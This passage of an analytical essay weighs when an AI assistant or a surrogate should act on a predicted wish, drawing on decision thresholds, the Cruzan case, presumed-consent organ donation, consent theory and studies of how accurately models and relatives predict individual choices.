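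Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve. A later measure, by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the net value of preserving when learning is possible. If the assistant waited until Friday and learned nothing, the expected loss would be 6, with 1 from the delay and 5 from deleting the folder anyway. The quasi-option value of what it learns on Friday is therefore 5. The net value of waiting is 4, after subtracting the loss of 1 from the delay, and the assistant should use this net value to decide whether to wait.

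Waiting is worth less if the information may never come. The chance that Friday will settle the matter has to be above 20% for the delay to be worthwhile. S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, may have left no more evidence to find. Once her relatives and doctors have read her letters and talked to her friends, waiting to learn what she wanted has little value, although waiting for a medical advance might still have some.

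### When holding back is the irreversible choice

Not acting when unsure is sensible if the system can still act later, but often it can't. The OECD notes that both costs and benefits can be irreversible. The formula for L_F applies equally to L_M, using the chance that someone notices the omission in time, the loss from making up for it, and the lasting harm if nobody notices in time.

A user's visa application is due at midnight, while she is on a plane. If the assistant submits it and she didn't want it, she can withdraw it when she lands and lose a £60 fee. If the assistant doesn't submit it and she did want it, she loses a £900 trip, because she can't notice the omission in time. The threshold for submitting is therefore a 60/960, or about 6%, chance that she wants it. An assistant that is 80% confident she does is still unsure in the ordinary sense, so under the maxim it would let the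 deadline pass.

At 20% confidence the formula still favours submitting. Submitting is then justified because it leaves the choice to her, since she can withdraw an application but cannot submit one late. A more useful maxim might be "when unsure, do whatever leaves the person most able to decide later". In an emergency, this usually means treating. Doctors can switch off an unconscious patient's ventilator if they later learn that she would have refused it, but they can't start ventilating her after she has died.

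This maxim also has limits. A blood transfusion might save the life of an unconscious patient whose religion may forbid it. Neither giving the transfusion nor letting her die can be undone, so the doctors can't decide by reversibility and have to compare the two losses directly.

### The Cruzan case

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about which error was reversible. Nancy Cruzan was in the same condition as S. She had crashed her car in January 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She never regained awareness, and staff at a state hospital fed her through a tube in her stomach. Medical experts testified that she could live for another thirty years.

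Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. A trial court allowed it, partly because she had told a housemate about a year before the accident that she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". *Art of Medicine* (2001) recounts that Missouri's Supreme Court reversed the decision, choosing to "err on the side of life". The court found her remarks unreliable and held that her parents could not make the choice for her without a formal living will or "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes.

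The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution allows a state to demand such evidence. "Clear and convincing" is an intermediate standard, stricter than the one for ordinary civil disputes. The majority gave it no percentage, but cited a New Jersey court's description of evidence that produces "a firm belief or conviction". The majority reasoned that a standard of proof distributes the risk of error, because the side with the heavier burden loses more of the uncertain cases, and that Missouri could put that risk on those who wanted to stop treatment. If a court wrongly continued the feeding, medical advances, new evidence of the patient's wishes or a change in the law might allow someone to correct the mistake, and her unexpected death might limit the harm, but nobody could correct a wrong decision to stop it. The majority also relied on the state's interest in preserving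 life and on the possibility that some families would abuse the power to decide.

If withdrawing the feeding is the act, the majority was saying that *d* is zero for a false attribution and above zero for a missed endorsement. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that both errors are irrevocable from the patient's point of view. He argued that wrongly continuing treatment prolongs a degraded existence and her family's suffering, and distorts the memory she leaves behind, and that a later decision to stop "cannot undo the intervening harm". He also thought a later decision was unlikely, and called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". He argued that the patient herself would have weighed the hope that medical advances would bring a cure, so that hope belongs in the estimate of what she would choose.

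The dispute makes a large difference to the threshold. Suppose that wrongly continuing and wrongly withdrawing would each carry a loss of 100 if permanent. If a wrong decision to continue had an 80% chance of being corrected soon, with a loss of 10, its expected loss would be 28 and the threshold for withdrawal would be 0.78. If the chance were 30%, and the delay had caused the patient a loss of 60 by then, the expected loss would be 88 and the threshold 0.53. On Brennan's view of the facts, reversibility raises the threshold only slightly above 0.5.

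Brennan also objected to the majority's description of continued feeding as the status quo. He argued that it was the status quo only because the state let hospitals keep patients on life support over their families' protests. Without that interference, the accident and the family's decision would naturally have led to Cruzan's death. Missouri demanded strong proof that she would refuse treatment but none that she would want it. The formula does not depend on which option counts as the status quo, because a threshold of 0.78 for stopping the feeding is the same as a threshold of 0.22 for continuing it.

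Later events gave some support to both sides. New witnesses testified that Cruzan had not wanted to be kept alive in this way, and on 14 December 1990 the trial judge found clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted the feeding to stop. She died twelve days later, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted* (1990). Brennan had thought it implausible that new evidence would turn up, but it did so within six months of the ruling. By then she had been unconscious for nearly eight years, the last three of them taken up by the legal fight, and no ruling could give those years back. The correction also depended on her parents, who kept looking for evidence.

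A strict rule against stopping treatment can make emergency care less reversible, because a decision to start a ventilator can be reversed only if someone is allowed to switch it off. Brennan quotes a New Jersey court's concern that people who cannot stop life support later may not attempt some kinds of care, which could lead to "hasty and premature decisions to allow a patient to die".

### Learning when some mistakes are irreparable

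A court may decide a patient's case only once or twice, but an assistant makes thousands of decisions for the same user and can learn from her answers. It cannot safely learn by trial and error if some of its errors are permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what they would do. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at every step, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

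Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions over time, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many compartments, where an answer about one gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks gets no answer for most compartments, so it has to guess, and it guesses wrong a fixed fraction of the time.

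The second theorem shows that the agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an algorithm could learn if no mistake were permanent. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero over time, as does the share of steps at which it asks for help. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It sometimes asks at random, and it always asks when the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) generalizes this method. The agent follows any algorithm that learns well in the standard setting while the situation is familiar, and asks for help when it is not.

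For an assistant that tidies files, this would mean asking about the first folder of old receipts and then treating similar folders the same way. The guarantee depends on similar situations calling for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. This assumption can fail, as with the file named .env.old, which held the only copy of a live service's credentials. Its name and age make it look like trash, so an assistant that compared files on those features alone would delete it without asking. The theorem also assumes a mentor with a fixed policy who always answers, whereas users change their minds and are sometimes away.

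The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. It limits how often the agent asks, and that limit falls more slowly when it takes more features to describe a situation. Ignoring terms that change slowly, halving the limit takes 64 times as many decisions with one feature and more than four trillion times as many with ten.

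## Whether false attribution is morally worse than failing to act

A user can lose eight hours of work if an assistant wrongly predicts her approval and deletes a folder she needs. She can lose the same eight hours if the assistant doesn't copy the folder off a failing disk when she would have wanted a copy. Many people would think the deletion was the worse mistake, even though the loss is the same. If they are right, a false attribution is morally worse than its harm alone would make it, and the confidence threshold for acting should be higher than a comparison of harms suggests.

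Ethicists have compared the two errors directly in the debate over organ donation. Under an opt-in policy, people who want to donate their organs after death have to register. Under an opt-out policy, as in Austria, France, Poland and Spain, the state treats all residents as donors unless they register an objection. Many people never register a choice either way, so somebody has to guess what they wanted. Removing organs from someone who was unwilling to donate is a false attribution, and failing to remove them from someone who was willing is a missed endorsement.

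### Gill's argument from fewer mistakes

The usual objection to opt-out is that surgeons will sometimes take organs from people who did not want to give them. Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, accepts that this will happen and defends the policy anyway. His argument goes as follows:

1. Respecting the autonomy of the dead means treating their bodies as they wished.
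2. Removing organs from someone who was unwilling frustrates a wish, and so does leaving them in someone who was willing.
3. Neither mistake is morally worse than the other.
4. The state should therefore adopt whichever policy makes fewer of these mistakes.
5. Most people are willing to donate.
6. Presuming consent makes fewer mistakes, so the state should presume it.

In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay explains why Gill puts so much weight on wishes. On a "non-interference" model of autonomy, nobody may interfere with a person's body without explicit permission. On a "respect-for-wishes" model, others should treat the body as the person wanted. Gill thinks the non-interference model is right for competent people but cannot guide the treatment of the brain-dead. A hospital has to do something with a brain-dead patient's body, but if she left no instructions, the non-interference model would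 rule out every option, including burial.

Surveys support the claim that most people are willing to donate their organs. Ortiz Millán (2019), in *Organ donation and presumed consent*, uses Gill's argument to defend an opt-out bill that Mexico's Senate approved in 2018. In a survey by the country's lower house, 73.8% of respondents were willing, 13.8% were not and 12.5% gave no answer. Only 5.2% had a donor card. Donors were supposed to give their consent before a notary, so most people's failure to register is weak evidence that they objected. He also cites a study in Iowa, where only 64% of the people who said they would like to donate had indicated this on their driving licence.

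### How much worse a mistaken removal would have to be

In this example, 100 people died without recording a wish. Seventy of them were willing to donate their organs, but nobody can tell which 70. In the table, each failure to remove a willing donor's organs is a loss of 1.

| Policy | Mistakes | Total loss if a mistaken removal is equally bad | Total loss if it is twice as bad | Total loss if it is three times as bad |
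|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presume consent | 30 removals | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Presume refusal | 70 non-removals | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Presuming consent does better unless a mistaken removal is more than 70/30, or about 2.33, times as bad as a mistaken non-removal. The act threshold gives the same result. At that ratio, the threshold is 2.33/3.33, or 0.7, which is the chance that any one of these people was willing.

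Gill's argument can therefore hold even if a mistaken removal is worse than a mistaken failure to remove. On the Mexican figures, presuming consent does better until a mistaken removal is about 5.3 times as bad, if people who gave no answer are excluded, or 2.8 times as bad, if they are all counted as unwilling. An opponent who accepts the rest of the argument has to defend a ratio at least that high.

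The break-even ratio also depends on who registers a choice. It falls from 2.33 to 1.17 if half of the 70 willing people would sign up under opt-in and none of the 30 unwilling people would object under opt-out. It rises to 4.67 if half of the unwilling would object and none of the willing would sign up.

Families also complicate the comparison. As *Taylor on presumed consent* (2014) points out, the United States and Britain have never presumed that silent people refuse, because relatives may consent for them. Ortiz Millán reports that American families turn down about half of requests when they see no donor card. If their answers had nothing to do with what the dead person wanted, they would refuse removal from 35 of the 70 willing people and allow it from 15 of the 30 unwilling ones. The break-even ratio would still be 2.33, because their decisions would amount to presuming consent half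 the time and refusal the other half.

Families who know something about the person do much better. If they judged 80% of each group correctly, they would make 14 mistaken non-removals and 6 mistaken removals. Presuming consent would then be better only if a mistaken removal were less than about 0.58 times as bad as a mistaken non-removal. A presumption is a prediction based only on the base rate, so even a modestly accurate judgement about the individual can beat it. Gill's argument therefore supports presuming consent only where nobody can make such a judgement.

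### What the critics deny

MacKay sees a donor register as a way to find out from competent people what others should do with them later, not as a way to decide what to do with brain-dead people. He argues that respect for autonomy requires asking them when the question is not unreasonably burdensome, the decision may really arise and the choice is likely to matter to them. In one of his cases, a surgeon knows that his patient may need a blood transfusion once she is unconscious, and that a fair number of people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses. MacKay thinks the surgeon has a duty to ask her before the operation whether she would accept one. Opt-out policies are not designed to get people's consent, so in his view they fail to respect autonomy however few mistakes result.

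The best reply is that some people will never answer. They may ignore the letter or die before it comes, and a hospital then has to decide without knowing what they would have said. MacKay has shown that the state should ask people, but not that it should make more mistakes about those who stay silent. He acknowledges that a duty to seek consent does not settle whether surgeons may take organs from someone who never gave it. Zambrano's *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent* (2021) also rejects MacKay's objection, although Zambrano thinks Gill's argument fails for another reason.

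The philosopher James Stacey Taylor rejects the claim that respecting the dead means honouring their wishes. He holds that events after a person's death can neither harm nor wrong them, and that respect for autonomy requires others to give people's wishes due consideration while they are alive. If he is right, neither mistake wrongs the dead person, so counting mistakes cannot show which policy respects them more. In a review of Taylor's book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, Olick (2013) notes that many established laws and policies rest on the opposite view. Taylor's objection does not apply to a user with a folder, or to S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, because both are alive when someone acts on a prediction about them.

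Zambrano rejects the principle that the state should adopt whichever policy frustrates the fewest wishes, and argues that Gill's main argument for it is flawed. The principle does have implausible results. If a clerical error put so many willing donors on the register of objectors that they outnumbered the real objectors, and nobody could tell them apart, ignoring the whole register would frustrate the fewest wishes. Few people would accept that. A refusal seems to have authority beyond its value as evidence of what someone wanted.

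Counting wishes also ignores how strong they are. Of the 100 people, 70 might be mildly pleased to donate while 30 believe that removing their organs would be a desecration. A defender of Gill could give the stronger wishes more weight, but would then have to estimate both losses and could no longer rely only on most people being willing.

For AI assistants, Gill's restriction matters more than any of these objections. He applies the respect-for-wishes model to people who can no longer decide, and keeps the non-interference model for those who can. The owner of the old folder is competent, and the assistant can usually reach her. His argument therefore does not justify deleting the folder on the grounds that 70% of users in her position would want it gone. It is much more relevant to S, who cannot decide and whose doctors have to do something.

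### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The failing disk example tests this better than comparing a deleted thesis with leftover clutter, because the user loses the same folder either way, while the losses in the other comparison are very unequal.

A stranger who wipes the disk does something much worse than one who notices it failing and walks on. The difference is smaller for an assistant whose job is to look after the files. A human archivist who let the disk fail with a spare drive on the desk could not excuse himself by saying that he never touched it. Deletion may still be somewhat worse, because a user who knows that her assistant overlooks things can make her own copies, but she cannot as easily guard against everything the assistant might do. This would justify a somewhat higher threshold for deleting than one based on the hours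 lost alone.

For S, whether a mistake does harm or only allows it depends on how one describes the options. If withdrawing her feeding kills her, then wrongly withdrawing it does harm and wrongly continuing it only allows harm. But one can equally say that withdrawal allows her condition to kill her, and that continued feeding does something to her body that she may not want. Wrongly continuing would then be the worse mistake. Bioethicists mostly see no moral difference between stopping a life-saving treatment and never starting it, which makes it harder to justify a high threshold by this distinction alone. The justices in *Cruzan* similarly disagreed about which option was the status quo.

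The distinction between acting and failing to act is also less clear in organ donation than it looks. Removing a kidney interferes with a dead person's body, but so does cremation, so leaving the kidney in place does not mean the body is left alone. Gill dropped the non-interference model for the dead for this reason.

### Rights against interference

A more promising argument is that people have rights against interference but usually no matching right to help. A user has a right that others not delete her files, but her flatmate doesn't wrong her by failing to clear her desk, even if she would have been delighted. A false attribution can therefore wrong her as well as harm her, while a missed endorsement may only leave her worse off than she could have been.

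This is a serious objection to the claim that the two mistakes in organ donation are equally bad. MacKay and Gill both assume that people have a right to decide what happens to their organs after death. Surgeons must not take a person's organs if she refuses, and they may take them if she is willing, but they don't have to. They do her no wrong if they decline because her kidneys are in poor condition. Gill could answer that the right to decide is what matters, and that either mistake can go against a person's decision. That answer is good when someone made a decision and told others, but weaker when she had only a leaning she never mentioned, because she had made no decision for the surgeons to go against.

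Rights clearly support caution with the folder, since deleting it would interfere with something that belongs to the user and keeping it would not. In S's case, they do not show which mistake is worse, because either mistake would go against a right of hers. Continuing the feeding infringes her right to refuse treatment if she would refuse it, and stopping it denies her care that her doctors owe her if she would want it.

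### Who bears the risk of a wrong guess

The third ground is that someone who acts on a prediction bears the risk of being wrong. In Bolinger's imagined world without consent, Beth bears that risk if she operates on Arnold. In the real world, his consent moves it to him. Signing the form may not make Arnold any surer of his own mind, so the chance that he really wants the operation might be 95% both before and after, but he now "owns" the 5% risk that he doesn't. A better predictor might raise Beth's confidence from 95% to 99%, but she would still bear the remaining 1% risk.

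For Bolinger, behaviour can transfer the risk only if people in the community generally know that it communicates consent, and anyone who does not want to consent can avoid it without undue burden. Telling a flatmate "feel free to borrow my car" meets both conditions. If the speaker said it without thinking and didn't mean it, she is partly responsible for the misunderstanding and can't complain that he took the car. Bolinger calls his mistake a reasonable error, as opposed to a merely rational error, in which someone has good grounds for believing that another person consented but that person did nothing to communicate it. The blameless doctor who relied on a consent form that her patient had never signed made a merely rational error, which is why she owed him compensation.

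Acting on a wrong prediction is nearly always a reasonable mistake at best. Suppose an assistant has watched a user delete newsletters for years and infers that she wants the latest one deleted too. Nobody thinks that deleting their own email gives others permission to do it, and she could avoid sending that signal only if she stopped tidying her inbox. Her history is good evidence about what she wants, but it does not make her responsible if the assistant deletes a newsletter she was keeping.

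The same conditions show why silence under an opt-out policy may not amount to consent. The political philosopher Ben Saunders argues that it does, provided the state has clearly told people how it will interpret their silence and they can opt out without unreasonable burden. MacKay replies that people must also understand that they are consenting. He cites a survey in which only 28% of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation. The figure was 19% in Austria and 21% in Spain, which both have opt-out policies. Bolinger does not require every individual to understand the signal, but it would be hard to call something public knowledge if four in five people don't know it. The survey asked about the rules in general, so it may understate how many people know that objectors have to register. Software companies face the same problem if they rely on a clause in the terms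 of service that lets an assistant delete old files unless the user objects.

Bolinger also argues that it would be unfair to leave people to bear the harm when others infringe their rights through blameless mistakes. If bad social conventions make others more likely to misread some people, those people are less secure than everyone else through no fault of their own. The case for compensating them is even stronger when the person who made the mistake benefited from it. An assistant that guesses what a user wants from what most users want could similarly leave people with unusual habits less secure, since it would make most of its mistakes about them.

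If the company behind an assistant reliably paid for data recovery and lost working time, a wrong deletion would harm the user less, so the threshold for acting on a prediction in the file case would fall. It would not fall to zero, because money can't replace some files and the company would still have made a mistake. Compensation could not lower the threshold in S's case, because nobody could compensate her for ending her life against her will.

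### A higher threshold or none at all

These grounds support two different conclusions. One is that a false attribution counts for more than the harm it causes. If deleting a folder and failing to save it would harm the user equally, the threshold for acting is 0.5. If infringing her rights makes the deletion three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75. On this view, a good enough prediction always justifies the act.

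The other conclusion is that some acts need consent, and no probability of endorsement can replace it. A surgeon repairing a patient's knee notices a harmless mole and is 99.9% sure that she would be happy for him to remove it while she is under anaesthetic. Most people would say he should wait until she wakes up. If he removes it and she is pleased, he has still made a decision that was hers to make. An act that the person endorses can still be wrong on the second reading, but not on the first.

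A small change to the formula allows for this. Let *w* be the wrong of acting without permission, which the person suffers whether or not she endorses the act. The expected loss from acting becomes (1 − *p*)L_F + *w*, while the expected loss from refraining is still *p*L_M. Acting is better when

*p* > (L_F + *w*) / (L_F + L_M).

Take an act for which a false attribution has a loss of 90 and a missed endorsement a loss of 10.

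| Wrong of acting without permission (*w*) | Act threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.10 (no probability is enough) |

Once *w* is as large as the loss from a missed endorsement, acting is no better than refraining, even if it is certain that the person would endorse the act. In the mole case, the patient gains very little from having it removed today, so even a modest wrong outweighs the benefit. A strict defender of rights would say that *w* cannot be weighed against the other losses, and that the surgeon must wait however much the patient stands to gain. That position is hard to maintain in an emergency, when the patient may die before anyone can ask her.

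Whether *w* is above zero depends partly on what consent is. If consent is only an attitude, as Alexander, Hurd and Westen hold, and the patient already has that attitude, the surgeon has her permission even though he doesn't know it. But the prediction is only that she would agree if asked. She has probably never thought about the mole, so she may not have that attitude yet.

MacKay's position falls between the two readings. He thinks it is permissible to intervene with someone's body without her consent if she cannot consent now or later and has expressed a clear preference for that specific intervention. A woman who never registered as a donor but told her sister she wanted to donate would qualify, as long as she had not also refused. If she had never mentioned it, removing her organs would not respect her autonomy, even if 90% of people like her were willing to donate. On this view, an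 email in which S said she would never want a feeding tube could matter in a way that an estimate based on her age and sex could not. MacKay thinks the same principle explains why emergency surgery is permissible. That seems doubtful, since few crash victims have ever mentioned the operation they need. A simpler explanation is that surgery is permissible because they would die without it.

The view that no probability is enough also works only if there is an option that doesn't require the person's consent. The assistant has one with the folder, because it can leave it where it is. S's doctors may not have one. If she never said anything about artificial feeding, they lack her permission to continue it, and she has not asked them to stop. A rule against acting on predictions would forbid both options, which is the problem Gill raised about the brain-dead. For patients like S, the asymmetry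 can therefore at most make one mistake weigh more than the other, so their doctors still have to compare the losses.

### When holding back is as bad or worse

Many of an assistant's choices involve no right against interference. If a user asks for a summary of her unread email, the assistant has to guess which messages she would want at the top. Putting the wrong one first does not wrong her any more than failing to put the right one first. The assistant only needs to compare the losses from each possible mistake, and if the losses are equal, it should choose the message she more probably wants.

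Standing instructions can reverse the asymmetry. Suppose the user has told her assistant to delete her screenshots every Friday. It has her permission, so *w* is zero for anything the instruction clearly covers, and if it left the screenshots alone it would be failing to do what she asked. The assistant still has to predict what she meant when the instruction is unclear, for example if one screenshot shows her boarding pass for Saturday. But she bears some responsibility for a misunderstanding that her own words caused, as the flatmate's friend would if she offered him her car without thinking.

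Registered organ donors have also left an instruction. Ortiz Millán notes that relatives often make the final decision about whether surgeons can use a person's organs. If they refuse when a woman has registered as a donor, the result is a missed endorsement that also overrides her recorded decision. It is hard to see why this would be less bad than taking organs from someone who had a mild objection and never mentioned it. Gill's claim that the two mistakes are equally bad overstates how bad a missed endorsement is when a person has said nothing, but it may understate how bad it is when she has recorded her wishes.

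A rescue can remove the need for consent. Bolinger allows that someone may borrow a mug without the owner's consent if that is necessary to save a life and would only mildly inconvenience the owner. Borrowing it is permissible because a life is at stake, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the owner would say. Lower stakes can also justify acting without permission when the person who benefits is the one whose permission is missing. For the user whose visa application is due while she is on a plane, wrongly submitting it would cost £60 and wrongly not submitting it would cost £900. Even if acting without her permission were as bad for her as losing another £100, the threshold for submitting it would only rise from about 6% to 17%.

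Benefits to other people may count in favour of an opt-out policy, but they do not show that the donors would have agreed. More than 20,000 people in Mexico were waiting for organs when Ortiz Millán wrote, and MacKay accepts that considerations like this might outweigh the policy's failure to respect autonomy. Saunders has also argued that refusing to donate is wrong, and that actual consent is therefore unnecessary. *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* (2010) objects that his reasoning supports "mandatory consent". Whether or not the objection succeeds, the claim that a person ought to agree is not a prediction that she would. An assistant that cancelled a user's poker subscription because she ought to want it gone would not be acting on an attributed endorsement.

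A person's refusal also limits what others may do to save her. If an unconscious patient needs a transfusion and nobody knows her religion, her doctors can treat her on the assumption that she would want to live. But if she refused transfusions while competent and aware that she might die, they may not give her one on the grounds that she will now die without it, because her refusal covered that situation.

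## How well models predict individual people's choices

A 90% threshold for acting is useful only if the system can predict people's choices well enough to reach it. Researchers have mostly tested such predictions on treatment decisions, survey questions and laboratory games. Few of these resemble the choices a software assistant faces, such as whether to delete a folder, so the evidence about these assistants is indirect.

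### What to compare a score with

A model might predict 73% of a woman's survey answers because it has useful information about her, or only because most people give the same answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports enough comparisons to distinguish these explanations. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family), took a personality test and played some games for real money. They repeated all of these two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each person, withholding the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would. The first results appeared in 2024, but the revised paper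 uses a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives that model's results on the survey.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
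| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting that everyone will give the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and telling the model a person's age, race, politics and similar facts adds only one point. A score of 60% is therefore well above chance but reflects almost no knowledge of the individual. The interview and survey together add another twelve points, which brings the model about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of the most common answer to the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers.

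Researchers often report the last column, normalised accuracy, because they think a model should not be penalised for missing an answer that the person herself would change two weeks later. But dividing by people's own consistency raises every score. A simulation that gets 27% of the answers wrong scores 92%, and even always guessing the most common answer scores 75%. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), one version of Park and colleagues' study reported 0.86 for interviews and surveys combined, compared with 0.74 for demographic facts alone.

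Normalised figures also make the digital twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, look better than they are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 71.7%, or about 87.7% of people's own consistency. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed that test and added a comparison with the average answer to each question. The average answer reached 92.6% of people's own consistency and the digital twins 89.0%, so the twins did worse than a method that predicts the same answers for everyone.

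A model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers can exceed her own consistency. Suppose someone answers a question at random, saying yes eight times in ten. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by her consistency) would be 118%.

Raw accuracy is the better guide to whether a system should act, because a user who loses a folder she wanted is harmed just as much when her wishes were hard to predict.

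### Predicting treatment choices

Without a model, the husband or parents of S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, would have to predict what she wanted, so the natural comparison for a medical predictor is a surrogate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a review of 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

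Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because many of these scenarios involved familiar situations, such as coma, in which choices are easier to predict.

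In these scenarios, knowing the patient gave surrogates no overall advantage over knowing what most people want. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is too harsh in describing surrogates as no more reliable than chance, since chance on a yes-or-no question is 50% and surrogates did better than that.

Relatives who predict a patient's wishes can be as accurate as a rule of following the majority's preference, but make different mistakes. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If doctors followed the majority's preference for 100 such people, they would be right for about 75 and would withdraw treatment from all 25 who wanted it. Relatives who judged 75% of each group correctly would also make 25 mistakes, but only about 6 would be wrongful withdrawals. The relatives would be the better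 guide if wrongly stopping treatment were worse than wrongly continuing it, and the rule would be better if the opposite were true.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents what it calls the first proof of concept of a predictor based on machine learning. Three models used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information that health records would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%, on people whose answers were not in the training data.

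*I Wish I Knew* reports that partners in the same Swiss survey answered an average of 1.9 out of 3 treatment questions correctly, or about 63%, which is a rough measure of how well partners predict. Predicting that everyone wants resuscitation would do about as well. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of respondents wanted it, and *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which weights the answers and uses a slightly different sample, reports 65.2%. The best model was therefore between 5 and 12 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the majority answer. This gain is modest, and it is approximate because the samples differ.

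Accuracy can depend more on the question than on the model. In the survey, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A program that gave this answer for everyone would be 92% accurate without any machine learning. That accuracy doesn't settle S's case, because the respondents were all at least 58 and S is 26, and because the program would be wrong about everyone who wanted treatment.

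The resuscitation answers also rest partly on a factual mistake. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for social differences and health. A model could predict these answers accurately and still be wrong about what people would endorse if they knew the facts.

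The figures for language models on treatment choices are harder to interpret. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* cites earlier work in which models such as GPT-4, from 2023, predicted patients' average choices with about 70% accuracy. Predicting what most patients choose is easier than predicting what one patient would choose. The abstract then describes a test of GPT-4 on individual decisions, but the patients were artificial, generated from a statistical model of real patients' choices about accepting a kidney transplant. Success on that test would show that GPT-4 had picked up the patterns in the statistical model, which real patients may not follow. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its failures would not show much about newer models.

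The *Dilemma Training* study of August 2026 reports a much larger advantage for AI, but with only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The model predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices correctly, compared with 55.0% for surrogates alone and 61.7% for surrogates with the model's help. These percentages would fit five decisions per pair, or 60 in total, with the model right on about 49 and unaided surrogates on about 33. If all 60 decisions were independent, the model's true accuracy would probably be between 70% and 89%. But one patient's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each patient's choices were equally easy or hard to predict, there would in effect be only 12 observations, and the range would be 53% to 95%.

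The study gives some reason to think that a model can do better than relatives, but it cannot establish an error rate for hospitals to rely on. Help from the model closed only a quarter of the accuracy gap between relatives and the model, so a hospital that left the decision to relatives could not assume that it would get the model's accuracy, even if they consulted the model.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

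An assistant often has to predict how a user will react to something the user has never faced. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing news. Each person's digital twin, GPT-4.1 given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, answered the same questions.

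The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one-sixth of the range, so the accuracy is 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in line with people's and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

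| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy score of 0.748 measures how close the predictions were to people's actual answers, not the share that were exactly right. Random answers score 0.629 because even a bad guess is seldom at the opposite end of the scale. Predictions based on the full personal record scored 0.002 higher than those based on demographic facts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

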